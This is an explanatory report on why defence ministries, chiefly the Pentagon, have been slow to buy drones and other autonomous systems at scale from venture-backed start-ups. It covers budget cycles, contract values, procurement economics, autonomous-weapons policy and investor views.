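# Why defence ministries have been slow to buy autonomous systems from venture-backed firms at scale

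## How a defence ministry buys, and what a venture-backed firm needs from it

Autonomous systems are drones, boats, ground vehicles and munitions that do part of their task without continuous human control, together with the software that runs them. Armed forces have usually bought such equipment from prime contractors, large established firms that deal directly with a ministry and subcontract parts of the work. Since the mid-2010s, venture-backed firms have emerged as a second group of suppliers. These young companies raise money by selling shares to investors who expect fast growth. They have raised a lot of capital but so far have won fairly few large orders.

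In the United States, venture investment in defence and dual-use companies far exceeds the contract money going to leading defence-technology firms. In *Defense Tech's Big Test* (2026), an essay for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Mela Louise Norman, a partner at the investment firm New Vista Capital and a former Pentagon official, puts that investment at roughly $40 billion in 2025, more than double the year before. In fiscal year 2025 the Pentagon committed $506.2 billion to contracts of all kinds. Fifteen leading defence-technology firms got $4.3 billion of it, or 0.8 percent, according to the Ronald Reagan Institute's *NSIB Report Card* (2026), an annual grading of the American defence-innovation system. The investment and contract figures are not directly comparable, because many dual-use companies make no weapons and the fifteen firms include SpaceX, whose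 main business is rockets and satellites.

Many founders and investors blame centralised buying for the delays. Whether they are right depends on which stages of a purchase take the most time and who can approve each stage.

### What the firms sell

Small attack drones that fly once are at the cheap end. The Pentagon intends to buy 200,000 low-cost drones by 2027, the Ronald Reagan Institute reports. For these drones, "at scale" means tens of thousands a year, from a factory that can change the design during production. Loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, cost more. The US Marine Corps ordered more than 600 of one type, the Bolt-M, from the venture-backed firm Anduril for $23.9 million, according to S&P Global. That is a little under $40,000 each if the price covers nothing else. This is a production contract, but a few hundred munitions will not keep a large plant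 busy for long.

For uncrewed boats, scale probably means dozens or hundreds of hulls. For uncrewed combat aircraft, jets that fly alongside crewed fighters, it means hundreds of aircraft over a decade or so, each costing millions. Another copy of autonomy software costs almost nothing to make, so its scale depends on how many vehicles run it and whether the ministry pays every year to use it. A software firm often also has to fit its product into somebody else's vehicle, and it needs the consent of the office that manages that vehicle.

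Most of these products are now harder to mass-produce than to prototype. The war with Iran drained American weapons stocks. Start-ups have shown that they can make cheaper weapons, but making them quickly in large numbers is difficult, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *A shrinking weapons stockpile is testing the Pentagon’s sweeping new strategy* (2026).

### One purchase, from need to spare parts

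This hypothetical example is American because the United States publishes more about its buying procedure than most countries do. Soldiers in an army brigade want a small attack drone that still works when the enemy jams its radio link.

Someone first has to write a requirement stating how far the drone must fly, what it must carry and how much jamming it must survive. Until November 2025, requirements for major purchases could then go to the Joint Staff, the headquarters that serves the heads of all the US armed services, for review under the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). Mansouri, McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Report on Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS)*, estimated that preparing and validating the two main documents took 852 days on average. The figure is rough because they worked from twenty Navy documents whose classified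 contents they could not see. But GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, also checked a selection of documents and found that none had met a target of 103 days.

In the Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered the Joint Staff to shut the system down. Each service now approves its own requirements, under rules that took effect on 15 January 2026, according to an official briefing, *Accelerating Capability Delivery through Joint Operational Problems & Portfolio Management*. In June 2026, GAO's auditors thought it was too soon to see any results.

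An approved requirement does not come with money. To be funded, the drone also needs a place in the Pentagon's budget process, called Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution, which dates from 1961. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes the sequence. Policy officials issue guidance on priorities. Each service writes a five-year spending plan, and an office of cost analysts reviews it. The comptroller's staff then check the budget for the plan's first year, which usually goes to the White House in December and to Congress in February. A cycle typically begins more than two years before the year in which the money is spent, so the cycle for money available in October 2028, when fiscal year 2029 opens, would typically begin before October 2026.

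Congress decides what gets funded. It can add programmes the Pentagon did not ask for and remove ones it did. It also votes research and procurement money in separate accounts, so a service that paid for a prototype out of research funds cannot use the same money to buy thousands. Someone must already have requested procurement money, perhaps before the prototype flew. Congress has passed appropriations late in 14 of the past 15 years, according to the Ronald Reagan Institute. In the meantime the government runs on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that extends last year's funding and generally forbids new programmes.

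Officials who want to move money to a better drone during the year must usually notify Congress or get its approval first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE)*. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, published in November 2025, proposes letting programme leaders shift funds more freely without going back to Congress.

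Once funding looks likely, a programme manager chooses a buying route. *Defense Acquisition Reform* (Oakley, 2025), testimony to Congress by a GAO director, lists an urgent route that should deliver in under two years, a middle route for things the forces can prototype or field within five years, a separate route for software and a longer one for major weapons. A more senior official approves the strategy at the main decision points. Then a contracting officer, who has the legal authority to bind the government, invites offers, compares them and signs an agreement. For a prototype, this is often an "other transaction agreement", a flexible contract outside the standard procurement rules.

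Testers from the service try the drone in the field, and if it does well enough the responsible official approves production. Government inspectors accept the finished drones, and the firm gets paid. The ministry then needs spare parts, batteries, training and repairs, plus regular software changes as the enemy alters its jamming. This support can last for years, and the ministry has to budget for it too.

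Steve Blank, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, estimates in *The Department of War Just Shot the Accountants and Opted for Speed* (2025) that the old American system took roughly 8 to 16 years to go from requirement to first deliveries. He allows a year or more for the requirement, three to six years in service laboratories, three or four more while a vendor builds prototypes, and then one or two years to first deliveries, or five to ten for something as complex as a ship. Similarly, major programmes now take over 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by GAO, the federal auditor.

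These figures are for missiles, ships and aircraft, and they overstate the wait for a small drone. A firm with a working product has already done the years of laboratory and prototype work at its investors' expense, but it must still wait about as long for public funding.

### How a venture-backed firm lives

Venture funds raise money from outside investors and aim to return it with a large profit, typically within ten years. They make that profit only when a company they own shares in goes public or another company buys it. A firm that takes their money therefore has to become much more valuable fairly soon.

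Venture investors fund a firm in rounds and expect a different return at each. *VCs as Transition Partners* (MacGregor and Halcrow, 2024) puts the expected return at 100 times the investment for seed investors, who pay for a first prototype; 10 to 15 times at Series A; 5 to 10 times at Series B, when production is meant to grow; and 3 to 5 times from Series C onward. The early targets are so high because most early bets fail and the winners have to cover the losses. Even at Series B, an investor who wants ten times the money in five years needs the stake to grow in value by about 58 percent a year. Small, steady orders, which might suit a family-owned engineering company, do not produce that kind of growth.

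Between funding rounds, a firm with $30 million in the bank and costs of $1.5 million a month has a runway of 20 months. MacGregor and Halcrow estimate that venture funding is available for one to two years, which is shorter than the Pentagon's budget cycle alone. A service can therefore like the prototype, start the paperwork the same week, and still have no procurement money when the firm runs out of cash. The period between a successful prototype and a production contract is called the valley of death.

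A prototype contract, a small award to build and test something, helps a firm by bringing in cash without the founders giving up shares. But it ends, and it carries no promise of a larger purchase. Norman's CNAS essay explains why that matters so much for hardware companies. Their later funding rounds can run to $100 million or more, to pay for factories and skilled staff, and investors at that stage want to see a route to a programme of record, which has its own place in the budget. A production order gives investors sales to put in a forecast and gives a bank something to lend against.

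Norman has a financial interest, since New Vista Capital invests in such companies and would gain from the multi-year commitments she wants Congress to make. Her point about the two calendars is still sound. a16z, another venture firm with money in the sector, gives founders much the same account, and tells them that the Pentagon's rolling five-year plan shapes long-term defence investment. But the Ronald Reagan Institute points out that the budget request for fiscal year 2026 came without one.

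### Ceiling, obligation and delivery

Contract announcements can mislead investors and newspaper readers because a single contract can have several dollar values. In an invented example, the Army signs a five-year framework contract with a drone maker, which fixes the terms in advance and leaves the quantities for later. Americans call this an IDIQ, for indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity. The price is $20,000 a drone, and the Army may order up to $100 million worth. The press release gives that $100 million ceiling.

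In the first year the Army orders 500 drones, which legally commits it to spending $10 million. This commitment is called the obligation. By December the Army has accepted 300 drones and paid $6 million for them. The contract's value could therefore be given as $100 million, $10 million or $6 million, depending on whether one counts the announced total, the obligation or the payments so far. If the Army never orders again, the firm will not receive the other $90 million, and it will be in serious trouble if it built a factory for 5,000 drones because of the announcement.

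The real gaps can be as large. The Pentagon's central AI office gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts with ceilings of $200 million each, or $800 million in all. The office obligated $170 million in the whole of fiscal year 2025, according to the Ronald Reagan Institute. S&P Global describes the Army's augmented-reality headset programme, which Anduril took over, as worth $22 billion, while GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) gives an estimate of $1.8 billion.

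The headsets also show that delivered equipment may go unused. The programme produced nearly 10,000 units of its first two versions, which did not meet soldiers' needs and are going into storage.

Obligations can mislead too, because the US government can end a contract for its own convenience, as the Navy did in November 2025 with four of the six frigates it had under contract. GAO also found that Pentagon offices feel pressure to obligate money quickly so they don't lose it to another programme, and that they often measure success by money spent. A rise in obligations is better evidence than a rise in ceilings, but it may reflect year-end spending more than weapons delivered to soldiers.

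### What "centralised" can mean

People who complain about centralised buying may be objecting to central control over writing the requirement, holding the budget or signing the contract. A government can centralise one of these powers and spread the others, and each affects a new firm differently.

Feinberg's memo of November 2025 returned control of requirements from the Joint Staff to the services, but it also set up a central fund, the Joint Acceleration Reserve. From fiscal year 2027, budget officials are to hold this money back from the general total and allocate it to the forces' most pressing shared problems. The stated purpose is to get useful systems across the valley of death. A service with a full budget may not give up a ship or a tank battalion to pay for a newcomer's drones, but it does not have to if the money comes from a central fund.

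Signing the contract is a separate step, and who does it varies by country. In the United States, many contracting offices can sign. Germany and France each have a central buying body, the BAAINBw and the DGA respectively, that signs most of the country's defence contracts.

The House Armed Services Committee's *Acquisition Reform Legislative Summary* describes its reform as "centralizing management of acquisition programs" under a single portfolio acquisition executive, an official who runs a group of related programmes and has authority over their plans and budgets. "Centralizing" describes the change as a programme manager would see it, but from the top of the Pentagon it looks more like delegation, because decisions that used to go up through several offices can now be made in one.

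Under all of these arrangements, the state is almost the only domestic customer that can buy an attack drone, and a firm generally needs its permission to sell one abroad. Where many offices can sign contracts, a company that the Army has turned down can still try the Marine Corps or the special forces, which matters a good deal to a firm with twelve months of cash left. But Congress funds the Marine Corps and the Army on the same schedule.

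## Why one central buyer tends to favour established suppliers

Economists call a market with a single buyer a monopsony. *Defense Market(s)* (2025), a paper prepared for the US Naval Postgraduate School, applies the idea to the Pentagon. In the textbook case the lone buyer pushes prices down, which hurts all its suppliers. New firms are hurt further because they spend most of their money before the buyer decides anything, and they have almost no other customers if it turns them down.

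Economists have studied defence buying less than its size would suggest. In *The biggest bang for the buck*, a survey for Germany's Kiel Institute, Carril (2026) attributes this partly to secrecy and partly to the difficulty of measuring what defence spending achieves. Even the American contract database, with more than 100 variables per contract, leaves out losing bids and unit prices. Much of the evidence behind the theory therefore comes from construction, medicines and other civilian purchases, and some of it may not apply to drones.

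### Promises about future orders

A drone maker with a good prototype needs a factory before it can fill a large order. The ministry would like the factory built, but it usually pays only when drones arrive. A promise to buy later would give the firm little assurance, because parliament sets a new budget each year and the official who made the promise may have changed jobs. The American government can cancel even a signed contract, as the Navy did with four of its frigates.

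Once the firm has built the factory, its bargaining position gets worse. A plant full of tooling for attack drones has few other uses. The ministry can offer a price that covers wages and parts but not the building, and the firm is still better off accepting than leaving the plant idle. Founders and investors expect this, so they don't build. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A budget cut does the same damage, even if nobody in the ministry intends to exploit the firm.

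An illustrative calculation shows how high the bar is. Suppose the factory costs $8 million, the hoped-for order is worth $100 million, and the firm would earn a margin of 20 percent on it before paying for the factory. Building before the order arrives makes sense only if

probability of the order × margin × order value > cost of the factory.

The margin on the whole order is $20 million, so the firm needs at least a 40 percent chance of winning the order. This calculation assumes that the factory is worthless without the order and that the investors don't mind risk.

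If the start-up expects the ministry to cut its margin to 10 percent once the plant is built, it needs an 80 percent chance of winning the order to justify building. A prime contractor that can add a line to an existing plant for $2 million needs only a 10 percent chance at the original margin. The prime will therefore build on a fairly vague expression of interest and the start-up won't, even if the start-up has the better drone. When officials later look for a company that can deliver quickly, only the prime has a production line.

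Officials may also have little reason to improve start-ups' odds. Bhattacharya (2021), whose work Carril surveys, modelled the research contests that the Pentagon runs for small firms. He estimated that more competitors and bigger follow-on contracts for the winners would benefit society but leave the sponsoring agency worse off. An agency that looks after its own budget will therefore admit fewer competitors and offer smaller contracts than would be best for society.

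Suppliers can also take advantage of the ministry. According to University of Warwick lecture notes on British defence buying, a contract for complex equipment is always incomplete, because nobody can specify every aspect of quality beforehand. After signing, the seller can take less care or reopen the terms. A ministry that fears this has a reason to prefer a company it expects to deal with for decades, because that company has future business to lose. A start-up that may not exist in two years can't offer the same reassurance, even if its founders are honest.

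Production experience also gives the established firm an advantage. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of total output cuts the cost of a drone by 15 percent. A firm that has made 8,000 can then build one for about 61 percent of what it costs a rival that has made 1,000. A buyer comparing today's prices would not learn whether the rival would be cheaper at equal volume.

One remedy is to pay a second firm to make the same product. Anton and Yao showed in 1987 that the threat alone can stop an incumbent from overstating its costs. In Riordan and Sappington's 1989 model, however, a second source benefits the buyer only when the cost of transferring the technology is moderate. If the transfer is expensive, the second firm can't compete, and if it is cheap, no firm wants to pay for the original research because a rival will get the production work.

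### Fixed costs and cautious officials

A firm pays some costs whatever the size of the contract, such as writing the bid, getting staff through security clearance and certifying its computer systems. If these came to $300,000 (an invented figure), they would be 15 percent of a $2 million prototype contract and 0.3 percent of a $100 million order. A prime contractor also spreads the cost of its permanent bid team and cleared staff over many contracts.

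Ruh Hussain, who used to work on the buying side of the Ministry of Defence and now works in investment, describes the barriers to new British suppliers in *How To Start a Defence Tech Startup in the UK* (2026). Most of the ministry's contracts require Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security certificate, and many require a stricter one. A start-up can't apply for its own security clearance. A government customer or an already cleared company has to sponsor it, and founders and officials put the wait at six to twelve months. A newcomer with no government customer may therefore have to start as a subcontractor, quite possibly to a prime.

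Central buying is more likely to disadvantage small firms through the size of its contracts than through its paperwork. An office that pools a whole army's demand will tend to award a few large contracts, and a company of forty people can't credibly bid for them. Paperwork could cost a small firm less under one central body with a single set of forms than under five separate buyers with five sets.

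Open competition ought to help newcomers, and it works well for simple goods but less well for complex ones. Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker studied an American rule that requires officials to advertise a contract on a government website if they expect it to exceed $25,000. Below that threshold, only firms the buyer contacts hear about the work. Advertised contracts drew 60 percent more bids and had prices 6 percent lower, but they also ran late and over budget more often. For complex purchases, the overruns more than cancelled the savings. An official buying something complicated may therefore reasonably invite a short list of firms, most of them probably familiar.

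That official also has a career to think about. If a start-up's uncrewed boat sinks on exercise, auditors will want to know why the ministry chose a company with forty employees, whereas most people will blame the prime if it delivers two years late. An official who takes a chance on a newcomer and gets a superb boat early may gain very little.

The Strategist's *In national security, governments still struggle to work with startups* (2025) argues that governments find new suppliers difficult mainly because officials have to fight their own system to take the risk. The European's *Are favouritism and fear holding back Germany's rearmament?* similarly complains that German decision-makers fall back on what they already know. It adds that the start-ups winning big German contracts seem to do so by hiring the primes' former lobbyists. Both are opinion pieces, but the incentive to avoid new suppliers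 is plausible, and economists have long taken such problems seriously. Rogerson's *Economic Incentives and the Defense Procurement Process* (1994), for example, considered incentive problems inside government as well as those between government and firms. Measuring the incentive would require records of which officials suffered for which purchases, and ministries rarely publish those.

Carril proposes giving trained buyers more freedom before a purchase and auditing them afterwards. This would save a lot of paperwork, but it might do less for the official with the sunken boat, because that official feared the audit.

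### Four people and one bank balance

According to Hussain, a company selling to a ministry has to persuade people in four roles. The end user, a soldier or sailor, can vouch that the product is useful. The problem owner, typically someone senior, ranks the need for it against all the others. The budget holder has to find the money in the current year. The commercial officer, whom Americans call the contracting officer, picks a type of contract that allows the purchase.

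All four must agree before a purchase can go ahead. Smith's *Defence Acquisition and Procurement* describes the buyer as a government of "warring tribes" facing arms firms with considerable market and political power. McKinsey's *Europe’s €1 trillion challenge for flexibility and scale* says that accountability in European programmes can be fragmented too, and estimates that reaching a contract for major equipment takes two to four years on average. McKinsey sells advice on such problems, and its estimate covers far bigger purchases than small drones.

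Start-ups usually meet soldiers first, because soldiers try the prototypes. Hussain advises founders that they have not started selling if they have met only the end user. A prime contractor with an existing programme has probably dealt with all four for years.

The four also work on different schedules. Innovation offices have small budgets that they can spend quickly, while other people plan the large budgets years ahead. Existing programmes are already in those plans. To fund a new drone, somebody has to take money from something else, and that person may never have heard of the firm. Hussain describes the typical result, in which the firm wins a small award, delivers a working prototype, impresses the soldiers and then hears nothing for eighteen months.

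A firm can run out of money while it waits for a production contract. The illustrative firm used earlier, again with $30 million in the bank and costs of $1.5 million a month, can operate for 20 months. If it takes six months to win a prototype contract, twelve to build the prototype and eighteen more to receive a production contract, the firm has to last 36 months. It would run out of money 16 months before the order and need another $24 million to reach it.

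It also has to seek that money while it is still building the prototype, before it can show investors what the soldiers thought, because it will have only $3 million left when it hands the prototype over at month 18. A $4 million payment for the prototype would cover less than three more months. To last 36 months on its own cash, the firm would have to limit its spending to about $830,000 a month from the start, a little over half of what it planned. A prime in the same position can move its engineers to another contract while it waits.

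It isn't clear how much of this is due to centralisation. The wait would still be eighteen months in a country with ten buying offices if all ten depended on the same budget. Central buying is to blame if it lengthens the wait by adding steps, or if another office with its own money would have placed an order in the meantime. A front-line unit that can spend its own budget is at least the user, the problem owner and the budget holder at once, which is one reason why purchases by Ukrainian combat units attract so much interest.

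### What is special about autonomous systems

Drones go out of date quickly. Ukraine fields around 400 types and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to The Strategist's article, makers replace the first version after users try it, and the replacement may not last long either. During an eighteen-month wait, the design can therefore go out of date and the firm can run out of cash. A detailed specification can go out of date too, because it describes a drone that could beat last year's jammers.

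If the ministry buys often, fast technical change should also help newcomers, because experience of building an obsolete drone is worth less. If it holds only one competition every five years, the winner becomes the established supplier for every version in between.

The usual procurement rules suit autonomy software badly. A ministry buys trucks by fixing a specification, testing an example, accepting the rest and paying for each one, but autonomy software is never finished in the way a truck is. For complex projects, ministries often reimburse a firm's costs and add a fee. A firm that wrote its software with investors' money has few costs left to claim under such a contract. Carril and Duggan found that American defence mergers between 1986 and 2001 led the Pentagon to use more of these cost-plus contracts, so a concentrated industry may reinforce the practice.

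Air Street Press, an investor's publication with an interest in the matter, complains that European ministries still rely on systems designed for buying hardware in peacetime. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) has better evidence, from a survey and interviews with business leaders at AI firms. These leaders found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracts, but wanted quick awards and room to revise the product instead of fixed requirements. The Pentagon already had a separate route for buying software, and new guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September 2026, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026).

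Control software can also lock customers in. CSIS notes that drone makers ship their own systems for commanding their drones, such as AeroVironment's AV_Halo and Anduril's Lattice. Once soldiers have trained on one of these, changing supplier means retraining them. Established suppliers can include newer firms such as Anduril, which is venture-backed.

The main American policy on the safety of autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Its strictest rules concern weapons that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not ban these weapons or require a human "in the loop", though people often think it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* makes this point about the 2012 version. An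 office that wants to develop such a weapon must either go through a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption.

That review takes place once before formal development and again before the forces receive the weapon, and the Pentagon can waive both rounds, according to Breaking Defense. As of 2019, the Pentagon had not required any weapon to go through the review. It is hard to establish what has happened since, because the Pentagon has said little about which weapons it reviews, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes. The forces also field some weapons as semi-autonomous even though they could run autonomously, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. That label may spare a supplier the senior review, but the customer then doesn't get everything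 the software can do. So there is little sign that the review itself has held up many purchases. Testing is probably the bigger burden for a small firm, which has to show that its weapon behaves properly when an enemy is trying to confuse it.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the 2023 directive and told it to review the text every year afterwards (Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*). The memorandum also ordered a review of procurement processes within 120 days (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The 90 days ran out on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is presumably still in force.

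In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would make the existing review a legal requirement and set criteria for testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon's own budget request, however, would cut the office in charge of operational testing by two-thirds. If both went through, fewer people would have to run more tests, and start-ups would wait for testing along with other suppliers.

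### The case for a single buyer

Centralisation saves money in most of the studies Carril surveys. Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009) estimated direct savings of about 28 percent in Italian public purchasing. Lotti and colleagues (2024) found that Italian agencies that didn't buy centrally also saved money, perhaps because the central price helped them bargain. These were ordinary public purchases, so the 28 percent figure should not be applied to combat drones. But weapons factories have large fixed costs and production gets cheaper with experience, so there are good reasons to think volume matters at least as much in defence. If ten brigades each order 1,000 drones from a different firm, they will pay the fixed costs of ten factories.

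Spare parts and training also give a central buyer reason to limit the number of models it buys. Ten kinds of drone need ten kinds of battery and ten repair courses, and a unit that runs out of batteries can't borrow from a neighbour that uses a different model. Different drones also need software that lets them share information. CSIS's paper on autonomy credits Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, with making the country's 400 drone types manageable, and criticises the American services for each building their own equivalent. It recommends that one cross-service body supply a common layer that the government owns and any manufacturer can connect to. Such a layer might help start-ups more than being able to sell to ten different offices, because they would not have to ask a competitor for access. However, according to the same paper, Delta grew from a digital map that volunteers made in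 2016. Its builders added functions as soldiers asked for them, so a common standard need not begin with a central requirement.

Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary a week after NSPM-11 to warn that rushed reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy might deliberately provoke such an accident to get an ally to close its bases to American forces. An accident with one unit's drone would then hurt all the other units. A brigade commander choosing a drone has little reason to weigh that risk, but a central office does. The Senate draft would also create a shared record of failures and near misses, which is more useful if every unit reports to it.

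Central control may also limit corruption. A unit commander with a budget and a favourite supplier is easy to bribe or flatter, and harder to watch than one office in the capital. The value of strict rules seems to depend on how capable the state's administration is. Bosio and colleagues (2022) compared countries and found that tighter procurement rules went with better results only where public administration was weak. The theory is that where officials were capable, the rules mostly stopped them from using their judgement. A ministry can have a central buying office without strict rules, or the reverse.

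A single buyer could also give a clearer signal of demand. In the example of the $8 million factory, suppose that one office has $100 million to spend and a 25 percent chance of choosing the start-up. The expected margin is $5 million, less than the factory would cost, so the firm doesn't build. If two offices have $50 million each and decide independently with the same 25 percent chance, the expected margin is unchanged and the firm still doesn't build. But its chance of winning at least one order rises from 25 to 44 percent, which could be enough to keep its investors interested. Dividing a budget can therefore keep more firms in business without raising the expected return on their factories.

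A central office with a large budget could help pay for the factory. Carril recommends that governments pay for production capacity as well as delivered units, an idea he takes from Covid-19 vaccines. Castillo and colleagues (2021) estimated that expanding vaccine production faster was worth $600 to $1,000 per course to society, while early deals paid the makers $6 to $40. No manufacturer would build enough at those prices, so economists proposed that governments pay part of the cost of plants in advance, for several candidates at once, and accept that some of the money would be wasted. Carril lists drones among the products that might suit such contracts. If a ministry paid half of the $8 million, the start-up would need only a 20 percent chance of the order.

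Carril wants Europe's governments to buy major equipment through a single market. He thinks that pooling demand would allow longer production runs, make the established national suppliers compete with each other and help new firms to enter. For innovation, he instead wants an independent agency whose managers can choose projects themselves and invite ideas that no official has asked for. He accepts that central buyers may give contracts to fewer firms, and suggests that they split large orders between suppliers. However, Anton and Yao found that split awards can make it easier for bidders to collude.

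### What each side should expect to see

Critics and defenders of central buying both expect many start-ups to be waiting for orders in 2026, so that backlog does not support one side over the other.

If central buying is the main obstacle, a firm should get production orders sooner where several offices can approve purchases independently, even when the total budget is no larger. Giving the services or combat units the power to sign contracts should raise new firms' share of the money governments commit, not just the number of prototypes. We should also see central offices keep buying from the same suppliers even after newcomers have beaten those suppliers in trials.

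If defenders of central buying are right, scattered purchases should lead to many small orders, higher prices and incompatible equipment, and few firms should grow large enough to run a proper factory. The big orders for new firms should come from central offices that have their own money and instructions to spend it on newcomers.

The budget calendar may also matter more than either side thinks. If so, giving a different office the authority to sign contracts would change very little until funding also arrived faster.

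A simpler explanation would be that some of the products aren't good enough. A list of contracts doesn't show whether a firm lost because its drone kept crashing or because an official preferred a familiar name. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to compare firms that were nearly identical when one got the award and the other didn't.

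## What investors and founders report

Founders and investors know things that contract databases don't record, such as how long officials went quiet after a successful trial. They also make money if ministries buy more from young firms, so it matters what each of them sells and whether their own spending is consistent with their complaints.

### A thesis and a poll

Bowne found that AI firms were drawn to the Pentagon despite its contracts. He did the research between 2019 and 2023 for a doctorate in law at the University of Adelaide. He sent a questionnaire to business decision-makers at AI firms of varying size, age and Pentagon experience, then interviewed a sample of them about the reasons for their answers. In the questionnaire, he asked them to compare the Pentagon with a commercial customer on points such as how long it took to compete for a contract and how much the work cost to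 carry out. He also asked whether they feared that military contracts would hurt their image, and whether they were comfortable with the Pentagon using their technology for lethal purposes.

Bowne concluded that the Pentagon's contract law and buying procedures were among the biggest barriers for AI firms. That counts against the idea that these firms stay away mainly because they dislike military work, though the people who dislike it most may not have responded.

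Bowne was a military lawyer and asked mostly about contracts, which is probably why he heard mostly about contracts. One of his six recommendations was for the government to study how its planning and budgeting system affects its appeal to AI firms, so he evidently did not think he had settled that question. His thesis can't show whether contract terms or the budget calendar do more harm. It also concerns the decision to enter the defence market. A company that sells AI to banks can do without the Pentagon's business, but a maker of attack drones has already entered the market and has few other customers.

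Defense Tech Signals, an industry newsletter, ran a much smaller poll, asking its readers and people on LinkedIn how defence companies should raise money. A majority of the 72 respondents favoured permanent private ownership, in which a company reinvests its profits and never has to find a buyer or list on a stock exchange. One respondent with long experience of public markets argued for listing earlier, so that founders would depend less on their venture investors.

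The poll drew 72 answers, so a majority could be as few as 37 people, and all the respondents chose to take part. The poll had no question about orders. At most, it suggests that some people who follow the industry think venture funds suit it badly. Comparing how long startups' cash lasts with the length of budget cycles already suggests a poor fit. The same issue of the newsletter featured Leonid Capital Partners, a finance firm that would probably gain business if founders turned away from venture capital.

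### What investors doubt

One worry is that the government won't fund the orders it announces. Defense Tech Signals uses a company's valuation to measure belief and its federal obligations to measure commitment. Chaos Industries had a valuation of $4.5 billion but obligations of only $3 million, although the obligations data undercount classified work. Leonid shows similar caution in its own business by arranging finance around contracts already awarded. It has put more than $400 million into over 80 companies, or roughly $5 million each. This approach helps firms that already have orders, but not those that need a factory before anyone will order from them.

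A firm that wins one order may also not get another. The Silicon Valley Defense Group, an industry body that publishes the NatSec100, a yearly list of 100 leading American start-ups, once accused the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies of offering "lip service and door prizes but no sustained commitments", according to Defense Daily's *Lots Of Capital, Not So Much Federal Contracts For National Security Startups*. The Silicon Valley Defense Group's (2025) announcement of that year's list was milder, but still described the gap between private investment and government awards as a risk to the sector.

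Repeat orders matter because investors have paid high prices for shares in defence start-ups. Early-stage firms have sold shares at valuations of 17 to 50 times their annual revenue, according to *Defense tech VC hit a record $37.9 billion last quarter* (Garfinkle, 2026). If a firm with $10 million in annual revenue raises money at 50 times that, it is valued at $500 million. If investors later value it at 5 times revenue, it needs $100 million a year for the earlier investors to break even. If it instead receives the same $10 million order every year, their shares will be worth a tenth of what they paid.

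Even steady orders may reach only a few firms. Aviation Week's opinion piece *Will Venture Capital Defense Tech Investments Pay Off?* expects some big winners and many losers, as in other investment booms. Analysts who sell data to investors put more of the responsibility on the firms. *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports that Jason Saltzman of CB Insights, which tracks start-up funding, said start-ups would have to prove in 2026 that they could turn funding into production at scale. Ali Javaheri of PitchBook, a rival data company, likewise said firms would next compete on manufacturing scale. If they are right, some firms waiting for orders could not yet fill them.

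Finally, investors doubt they can sell their stakes at a good price. Dealroom, which tracks start-ups, recorded 21 sales and listings, or "exits", of defence-technology firms in NATO and allied countries in 2025, up from an average of eight a year from 2021 to 2024, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Europe's $10.5B defence tech boom and the exit gap underneath it* (2026). By these figures exits are rising, although Nexithon calls this the worst exit drought in the sector's history.

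The main difficulty is the size of exits. Exits in 2025 were worth $18.6 billion, and the projection for 2026 is 31 exits worth $15.4 billion, so the average would fall from almost $900 million to about $500 million. Europe's venture-backed defence start-ups alone are worth $44 billion on paper, nearly three times the projected exits for the whole alliance. Ferrara, an investor whose comments Nexithon relays, points out that a business software maker has many potential buyers, whereas only a few large companies would buy a weapons firm. A start-up that supplies a ministry may therefore depend on one of that ministry's prime contractors to buy it.

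### FitzGerald's two markets

In *A Tale of Two Markets*, an essay written in late October for the military affairs website War on the Rocks, Ben FitzGerald (2026) argues that record investment and desperate start-ups exist side by side because the sector has split in two. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the sector as a whole is booming or about to collapse. Firms in one market, which he calls London after Dickens, have production contracts and revenue that recurs every year. Firms in the other, Paris, depend on prototypes, pilots and whatever discretionary money an official can find.

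In his account, Paris still offers opportunities but is under growing pressure, while the large new sums go mostly to firms already in production. He thinks investors should judge London's risks separately. A production contract is how a start-up gets access to the larger sums, and he thinks start-ups without one should prepare for mergers.

He also expects any failures to be quiet, because investors don't advertise their losses, auditors have little reason to investigate when little public money is at stake, and the Pentagon will keep announcing innovation regardless. This is plausible but hard to disprove, since it fits few bankruptcies as well as many. A better test would follow every firm that won a prototype contract in a given year and count how many had raised money or won orders three years later. The NatSec100 lists allow only a partial version, because they leave out firms that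 never came close to the top 100. *Where do great defense startups go?* (Pickard, 2026) compares the four lists published since 2023 and notes that even slow, multi-year purchases have had time to produce contracts since the first list.

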